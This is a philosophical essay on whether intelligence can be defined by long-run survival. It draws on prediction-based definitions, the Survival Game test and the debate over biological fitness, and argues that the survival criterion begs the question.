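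Persistence explains why the predictors we meet usually try to stay alive, but it does not make them intelligent. Agüera y Arcas says that the value living things place on being alive comes from "something like a tautology", since only those that are still alive can make predictions. Deleting a language model after a week would not show that it lacked intelligence. Agüera y Arcas regards today's language models as truly intelligent because they predict, and he does not ask how long any of them will last.

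### Whether prediction needs a goal

A prediction has to come true to be a good one, so intelligence defined as prediction still requires a kind of success. It does not obviously require a goal, since astronomers can predict an eclipse without wanting it to happen.

Defining intelligence as prediction is difficult because there are endlessly many things to predict. Agüera y Arcas imagines a bacterium with a hundred receptors, each of which may or may not hold a food molecule in any given millionth of a second. That gives 100 million bits a second, but the bacterium needs little more than their average. A rival that could predict which receptor the next molecule would hit would be making a much harder prediction, but it might still starve. We can't say which of the two is better at prediction until we decide which predictions matter.

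Agüera y Arcas accepts this. He thinks that "accurate" is best understood as useful for predicting the future, and that "useful" means good for someone. In an interview on the MIT Poggio Lab website, he says that a brain predicts the results of different actions and picks "the better future". Someone or something has to determine which future is better.

Chen examines six kinds of definition of intelligence and finds those based on prediction the most promising, but says they don't adequately explain how predictions relate to behaviour and benefits. He therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions. He calls the second ability "gainability".

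Suppose frost comes on 20 nights out of 100 and destroys $1,000 worth of a farmer's fruit each time, unless the farmer spends $100 to cover the trees that night. One farmer predicts 18 of the frosts and has four false alarms, but never covers his trees, so he loses $20,000. His neighbour predicts only 14 and has ten false alarms, but acts on every forecast. She spends $2,400 on covers and loses $6,000 to the frosts she missed, for a total of $8,400. If he had acted on his forecasts, his total would have been only $4,200.

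The first farmer is the better forecaster, but most people would think his neighbour was behaving more intelligently. They might change their minds if they learned that he was about to cut the trees down and did not want the fruit. To judge whether someone has benefited from a prediction, we need to know what they want, or decide what is good for them. Chen's proposal therefore partly defines intelligence by success, although the benefit need not be survival.

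Gainability also has to mean skill in choosing how to act on a prediction, not the physical power to carry out the action. Otherwise Chen's own objection to problem-solving definitions would apply to gainability too, and a person would become more intelligent by sitting inside a strong robot, because the robot could cover the trees faster.

### Survival as one goal among others

Some theories tie intelligence much more closely to staying alive. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argues that rationality depends on the processes that keep bodily conditions, such as temperature, within safe limits. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela describe living as a process of cognition. These views might seem to imply that only a living organism could be intelligent.

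Ma and Narayanan (2026) reject this conclusion in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They argue that intelligent agents don't have to be organisms just because all of them so far have been. They call survival "just a difficult and long-spanning goal" in a changing world, and argue that another goal could require as much intelligence if it were complex enough and the agent pursued it in a complex enough environment, which could be entirely digital.

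They define intelligence by four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. They say an agent also needs grounding, meaning that its symbols are consistently connected to something outside them, but doesn't need a body. Their example is a language model that has to earn a certain amount of money online by a deadline. It might sell small pieces of software, compare what each method earns and put more effort into the best one. A human helper would transfer the money and get past checks designed to keep out bots, but would contribute no ideas.

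For this agent, as for a paperclip maximiser, staying switched on would only be a means to some other end. Agüera y Arcas could answer that the agent's abilities still come from survival, because everything that learns either evolved or had a designer that evolved. That may be true, but it concerns where intelligence comes from, and intelligence need not involve survival just because its origin did, as a clock need not be alive just because a living person made it.

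I think Ma and Narayanan are right to treat survival as one goal among many, but they concede too much when they say it is so difficult that it requires intelligence. Bacteria survive, and presumably they don't understand cause and effect, one of the four properties in the definition. Survival may be much harder for some organisms than for others.

### The Survival Game

In *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose a test of machine intelligence modelled on natural selection. They imagine the members of a species queueing outside a room. Each goes in, answers a question, and disappears if the answer is wrong. The species passes if at least one member answers correctly. The fewer members it loses before then, the more intelligent it is.

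In Zhan and colleagues' actual test, the Survival Game, a single subject keeps trying until it finds the solution, and its score is the number of failures before that. This number varies from one problem to another, so they look at its average and its variance, which measures how widely the numbers are spread. They sort subjects into three levels by how quickly large numbers of failures become rare.

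| Level | When the number of failures doubles, it becomes | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | less than 4 times as rare | infinite | infinite |
| Capable | 4 to 8 times as rare | finite | infinite |
| Autonomous | more than 8 times as rare | finite | finite |

The average number of failures can be infinite even if every problem has a solution. Suppose doubling the number of failures makes it exactly four times as rare. There are twice as many numbers between 200 and 400 as between 100 and 200, and each is twice as large but a quarter as likely, so the two ranges add the same amount to the average. The range from 400 to 800 adds that amount again, as does every doubling after it, so the average grows without limit. In practice the number of possible answers is limited, and Zhan and colleagues use "infinite" for a search that takes about as much work as trying them all.

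A finite mean therefore means that the subject can usually keep searching until it succeeds. If the variance is also finite, it can do so reliably, without occasional searches that go on almost forever. Zhan and colleagues think a machine needs both a finite mean and a finite variance before it can work without supervision.

Zhan and colleagues tested AI models by having each one rank the possible answers and counting how many it placed above the correct one. A simple linear program reached only the Limited level at recognising handwritten digits, while a network designed for images came close to the Autonomous level. Most models were at the Limited level on harder tasks in vision, search, recommendation and language. They projected that a model would need 10^26 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to reach the Autonomous level for language in general. The chips to hold it would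 cost 40 million times Apple's market value.

That projection assumed that the trend in existing models would continue, and it has not held up. By late 2026, models could learn the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 as efficiently as good human players, without chips worth 40 million times as much as Apple. The test behind the projection was also strict with language models, because it compared their choices with one human-written answer. If the human wrote "large" and the model preferred "big", that counted as a failure. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that this method can overstate failures. They assumed that it does not affect the level a model reaches, but had not yet checked this.

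Despite its name, the Survival Game measures how much a subject has to search before it succeeds, not whether it survives. In the story of the queue, a species dies out if it runs out of members before one of them finds the answer. Bacteria that needed a million attempts could survive if there were a billion of them, while a species of five animals that needed ten attempts would die out. Zhan and colleagues leave population size out of the actual test because researchers would disagree about how many attempts to allow. Without that limit, a model that fails a thousand times can still try again. The test also doesn't record what happens after the subject succeeds.

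Even as a measure of search, the number of failures depends on how common the solutions are. Blind sampling in BFF takes about 29 million attempts to find a self-copying program, out of roughly 10^154 possible programs. Every attempt has the same chance of success, so the number of failures has a finite mean and variance, and the sampling would qualify as Autonomous. Zhan and colleagues take a finite number of failures as a sign that the subject has ruled out many possibilities in advance, but blind sampling rules out none and succeeds only because self-copying programs are fairly common in BFF.

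## Fitness in biology: is a definition by survival circular, and which outcomes count?

Biologists have long argued over the word "fitness", which seems to mean survival. According to Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection, organisms differ in ways that affect how many young they leave, and the young inherit those differences. In 1864 the philosopher Herbert Spencer summed this up as "the survival of the fittest". Critics object that if the fittest organisms are simply those that survive and reproduce, the slogan means only that the survivors survive, and no fossil or experiment could count against that.

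Some biologists have defined fitness in ways that invite the complaint of circularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* quotes C. H. Waddington, who wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes [eggs and sperm] to the next generation".

We could instead define fitness by how well an organism's traits solve the problems of living in its environment. A white coat, for example, solves an Arctic hare's problem of hiding in snow. But nobody has a complete list of these problems or a common scale for rating the solutions. Hiding also probably counts as a problem because hares that can't hide leave fewer young, so this definition faces the same objection of circularity.

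### Luck and the identical twins

In 1959 the philosopher Michael Scriven imagined identical twins living in the same environment. In the version most often told today, lightning kills one twin before it has any young, and the other has several. They had the same genes and bodies, so it seems wrong to say that the survivor was fitter when it was only luckier. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) gives the similar case of a well-camouflaged butterfly that a predator happens to eat, while a conspicuous one survives by chance. If fitness were the number of offspring an animal actually left, the conspicuous butterfly would be fitter.

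In 1979, Susan Mills and John Beatty proposed to avoid the circularity by defining fitness as a propensity, meaning an organism's tendency to survive and reproduce in a given environment, whether or not it actually does. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. In the same way, a camouflaged butterfly can be fitter than one without camouflage and still get eaten.

Fragility explains why a glass breaks because it depends on the glass's structure, which we can examine without breaking it. To explain survival, fitness likewise has to depend on an organism's body and behaviour. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the theory that people take longer to read words they find less predictable. If researchers estimate a word's predictability from how long people took to read it, no reading time could contradict the theory.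 The remedy is to base the estimate on something else about the reader, such as working memory.

Even after the repair, "fitter organisms will probably leave more descendants" is nearly true by definition. But we can still test claims about particular traits, such as whether camouflage makes a butterfly fitter. In the same way, we can test whether penicillin tends to cure people, even though it is trivial that medicines with that tendency will usually cure them.

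### Problems with the repair

In *Fitness and the Twins*, the philosopher Sober (2019) points out that the twins in Scriven's example can't have been standing in exactly the same place. If a twin's exact position counts as part of its environment, the dead twin was in a more dangerous environment and so was less fit. Scriven said that position doesn't count, but he didn't explain why. The banknote game raised the same difficulty, since the more facts we include, the closer expected success comes to actual success.

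Sober answers that biologists study the fitness of traits, not of single organisms. An organism lives only once, and we can usually learn as little about its fitness from that one life as we can about a coin's bias from one toss. But if we toss 1,000 coins once each, the proportion of heads will usually be within about three percentage points of the coins' average probability of landing heads. Biologists can estimate a trait's fitness in the same way, from the many organisms that share it.

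They also have to decide what to average. Suppose two types of organism each breed once, at a year old, and then die. One type always leaves two offspring, while the other leaves one and three in alternate years. Both average two a year, but after ten years an organism of the first type has 1,024 living descendants and one of the second type has 243.

In *The Two Faces of Fitness*, Sober (2001) describes a more extreme case. Every year a population has a 90 per cent chance of growing by a tenth and a 10 per cent chance of losing 70 per cent of its members. On average it grows by 2 per cent a year, so a population of 1,000 has an expected size of about 7,200 after a century. But a typical century contains 90 good years and ten bad ones, which would leave about 31 members. A few lucky populations become enormous and pull up the average, while almost all the others eventually die out. A way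 of life can therefore score well on expected numbers even though it almost always ends in extinction.

Biologists measure fitness differently in different cases. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) lists several measures, including the chance of surviving to breed, the expected number of offspring and the growth rate of a population. *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure* (2018) suggests that an individual's fitness may have no fully satisfactory definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that critics could then call the theory empty again, because choosing the right measure often means assuming what the theory should explain. Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, argues that the idea of fitness as a propensity can withstand all these problems if we understand it properly.

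### From fitness to intelligence

A defender of the survival criterion can follow Mills and Beatty and define intelligence as a species' tendency to survive. A species then doesn't count as intelligent just because it was lucky enough to survive, but the definition does not explain why survival should be the outcome that matters.

Biologists want to explain why some traits spread. Traits spread when their owners survive and breed, so biologists define fitness by those outcomes. Sober recounts that "fitness" originally meant vigour, or how well an organism fitted its surroundings, so a peacock's gaudy tail did not seem to contribute to it. Biologists widened the meaning because their theory also had to account for the number of offspring. In a simple case, they now multiply an organism's chance of reaching adulthood by the number of young it can then expect. A trait that doubled an animal's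 lifespan but made it sterile would have a fitness of zero. Nobody has a theory of intelligence that needs the long-run survival of species in this way.

The tendency to survive also depends on particular traits, such as a tortoise's shell, the ability of grass to grow back after grazing, and human reasoning. If all such traits count towards intelligence, then intelligence is just a kind of fitness, and a tortoise owes part of its intelligence to its shell. If only learning and reasoning count, we have to recognise them before we know how well they help a species survive, so we are using a process definition with survival as an extra requirement.

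### What the definition costs

If intelligence means whatever keeps a species alive, "intelligence may cause extinction" is a contradiction. Sternberg accepts this and says that if a set of skills turned out to be fatal, almost any label would suit it better than "intelligence".

Klotz argues that general intelligence is dangerous to the species that has it. This can be true or false only if we can identify general intelligence without first asking whether the species survived. Klotz mostly identifies it by flexible thinking about many kinds of problem. But he also calls intelligence an evaluation of how well a system deals with its situation. A species that destroys itself has dealt with its situation very badly, so applying this idea to whole species could make his thesis contradict itself.

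Sternberg's definition doesn't remove the danger, because the same abilities could still cause extinction, whatever we call them. The definition could also mislead people. Suppose a government minister asks advisers whether a new technology could end human life, and they reply that intelligence, by definition, never destroys a species. The minister may feel reassured, although the advisers have said nothing about the technology.

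### The objection step by step

We can set out the charge that the survival criterion begs the question as follows:

1. People disagree about whether a species that solved very hard problems and then destroyed itself was intelligent.
2. The survival criterion defines intelligence as whatever keeps a species alive in the long run.
3. By this definition, the species was not intelligent.
4. Those who think it was intelligent reject the definition, and they have no independent reason to accept it.
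5. An argument begs the question if it depends on a definition that the other side rejects and has no independent reason to accept.
6. Therefore, anyone who uses the survival criterion to settle the disagreement begs the question.

A defender of the criterion has the best chance of denying the fourth step, because the first three are the hardest to deny and the fifth is roughly what begging the question means. To do so, the defender needs a reason for choosing survival that would appeal to someone who has not already chosen it. Sternberg and Klotz suggest four such reasons, although Klotz offers his as reasons for measuring a species' success by survival, not for defining intelligence that way.

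### Survival as the precondition of success

Klotz rightly calls persistence the precondition for all other measures of success, since an extinct species can't achieve anything more. Any species with plans for the future therefore has a good reason to stay alive.

But a precondition for something is not the same as the thing itself. Composers have to eat to compose, but those who eat better don't necessarily compose better. Dying also doesn't undo what someone has already achieved. Mozart died at 35 and his rival Salieri at 74, but we can't judge whose operas are better by how long each man lived.

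A precondition also sets only a minimum. A species that needs 10,000 years to discover quantum theory has to last that long, but lasting another hundred million years would not make the discovery any more intelligent.

### What intelligence is for

Sternberg asks what intelligence is for, if not adaptation. His question assumes that we should judge a thing by its purpose. This is often reasonable, as when we call a knife bad because it is too blunt to cut.

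Natural selection, however, does not necessarily favor traits that help a species survive in the long run. Suppose a species has ten males and 90 females, and each female has two young. The ten males father all 180 young, an average of 18 each. A mother who has sons can therefore expect far more grandchildren than one who has daughters, and a tendency to have sons will spread until the sexes are about equal in number. With 50 males and 50 females, the species produces only 100 young, so selection has nearly halved the number of young, even though the mothers who had extra sons had more grandchildren. The biologist R. A. Fisher explained sex ratios in this way, and Sober uses his model to show that biologists sometimes have to count grandchildren to see which parent is fitter.

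The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard argues instead that selection maximises how long a lineage persists, and that reproducing is only one way of persisting. His view helps with cases such as a termite colony and the fungus it lives with, where it is hard to say what would count as an offspring. Even if he is right, his account is of fitness, which bacteria and grasses also have, so we would still need a reason to call it intelligence.

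We also don't have to judge a thing by what it evolved for. Human hands helped our ancestors survive and breed, but we don't judge a pianist's hands by whether they help her survive or have children. Sternberg could reply that intelligence is different because so much depends on it, but that is a reason to care how people use it, not to define it by the results.

### Neutrality between species

Klotz complains that people choose standards of success that suit humans, such as technology, and then find that humans rank highest. He imagines a cheetah that can think about evolution and concludes that speed is the most valuable trait, and a blue whale that prefers size. Persistence seems fairer because we can measure it in any species, with or without a brain.

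Klotz likes persistence as a measure because it favours no particular level of mental ability. That makes it useful for testing whether intelligence helps a species last, which is what Klotz wants to know, but it also makes persistence a bad measure of mental ability and so a poor way to define intelligence. Similarly, we can weigh a whale, an oak and a bacterium on the same scale without learning anything about their minds.

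Persistence is also only one of several standards that apply to every species. Plants rank first by total mass and bacteria second, with about 70 billion tonnes of carbon, while humans make up a tiny share. Insects rank high by number of species, with roughly 200 times as many as mammals. Humans rank high by geographic range, since they live on every continent. Klotz admits that the choice between such standards depends on values. Choosing persistence because it seems neutral is therefore also a value judgment.

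### Values in every definition

Sternberg also asks why preventing the destruction of our species should be a matter of values when finding the next number in a series is not. The question is fair, because someone had to decide that intelligence tests should include number puzzles rather than finding water in a desert.

Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Making Intelligence*, give the example of "open-minded", which describes how someone responds to new evidence and also praises them for it. They argue that "intelligent" works the same way, because calling someone intelligent is partly describing what they can do and partly saying that it is worth being able to do.

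Some psychologists try to avoid value judgements by studying only g, the factor common to scores on different mental tests. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that g covers only part of what interests psychologists, and that practical uses influence which abilities researchers consider important. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed the first intelligence test, in 1905, to help schools identify pupils with learning difficulties. *The Problem with Intelligence* traces the values in the concept of intelligence to its use to justify some groups ruling others, including colonial rule and men's rule over women.

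Leaving goals out of a definition of intelligence is also a choice. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, say that definitions such as Legg and Hutter's encourage engineers to build machines that pursue any goal they are given and cannot question it. Someone who wanted machines to be able to disagree with us about goals might count that ability as part of intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues favour Attard-Frost's account of intelligence as "value-laden cognitive performance", in which values help determine what counts as performing well.

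This defence works against anyone who rejects the survival criterion merely because it depends on values, but it gives us no reason to choose survival over some other value.

The values also differ in what they let us find out. "Health" is another thick concept, and doctors choose signs of health, such as blood pressure and how far someone can walk, partly because they care about people's well-being. They can then find out whether healthy people live longer. If "healthy" meant "long-lived", that would be true by definition, and a fit woman of 30 who died in an avalanche would count as unhealthy. Choosing number puzzles as a test of intelligence also takes a value judgement, but we can still ask whether people who are good at them protect their species or endanger it.

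### How long the long run is

Even if we agreed to judge intelligence by long-run survival, we would have to say how long the long run is. Two hypothetical lineages, A and B, show why. A faces a constant risk of extinction and lasts ten million years on average, so its chance of surviving t million years is e^(−t/10). B has an even chance of dying out almost at once, perhaps because of its own inventions. If it survives this crisis, it faces a constant risk from then on and lasts a billion years on average, so its overall chance of surviving t million years is 0.5e^(−t/1000).

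| Time | Chance that A survives | Chance that B survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 90.5% | 50.0% |
| 5 million years | 60.7% | 49.8% |
| 7 million years | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| 10 million years | 36.8% | 49.5% |
| 100 million years | 0.005% | 45.2% |

A is more likely than B to survive any period shorter than about seven million years, and B is more likely to survive any longer period. Someone who disapproves of dangerous inventions can therefore make A count as the more intelligent lineage by choosing a period of one million years, while someone who admires them can choose 100 million years and make it B.

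Sober discusses a similar pattern in fitness and sees no paradox in it. One baby may be more likely than another to reach the age of 20 but less likely to reach 60, so we only have to say which age we mean. Biologists can likewise specify whatever period suits the problem when they discuss fitness. Millstein defines fitness as the ability to survive and reproduce for "a specified number of generations", which makes the period part of the definition.

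The same solution sounds odd for intelligence. We would have to say that A is more intelligent over five million years and B over ten, even though both forecasts are about the same two lineages with the same brains. To say which lineage is more intelligent, we need a reason to prefer one period.

The biologist J. M. Thoday suggested judging fitness by the chance of leaving descendants after 100 million years. The philosopher Robert Brandon objected that nobody could estimate that chance. Sober agrees that the near future is easier to predict, but points out that we can sometimes learn more from fossils and family trees about which traits succeeded in the long run than about how well they did in any one generation. Such evidence helps us judge the long-term fitness of horseshoe crabs, but the human record is too short for us to do the same for humans.

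We could avoid choosing a time period by looking infinitely far ahead. The philosophers Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey define an organism's fitness by what would happen to all its possible lines of descent as the number of generations increases without limit. This solves many of the earlier problems with averages. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, fitness is then zero if every possible line eventually dies out. If no life can survive after the stars burn out, a measure of intelligence built this way would give humans, bacteria and both imaginary lineages the same score.

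### Whose survival, where and in what condition

We would also have to decide whose survival counts. Sternberg mentions the survival of other species as well as our own. If other species count, we would have to decide whether to include viruses such as smallpox, which humans benefited from eradicating, and how to weigh the survival of beetles against that of whales. Even the survival of a single species can be unclear. If humans slowly evolved into something that could no longer breed with people like us, a biologist might say that *Homo sapiens* had died out, even though every generation had left children.

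The environment matters just as much. A species of flightless bird might live on an island without predators for ten million years, then die out within a century of a ship bringing rats. If we measure the species' intelligence by its tendency to survive in its current environment, its intelligence falls when the ship arrives, before any of the birds has met a rat. If we measure it by how the species would do in many environments, we have to decide how much weight to give islands with rats, as Legg and Hutter had to weight their environments.

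Quality of life might also count as an outcome. Klotz concedes that a species' capacity for understanding and creativity may matter however long the species lasts, and Sternberg wants species to thrive as well as survive. Suppose humans could live for a million years in underground shelters, eating algae, or for half a million years above ground with forests and music. People could reasonably disagree about which to choose. If thriving counts towards intelligence, we have to settle that disagreement before we can say which choice is more intelligent. Two species with the same mental abilities could also get different scores because one lived on a more pleasant planet.
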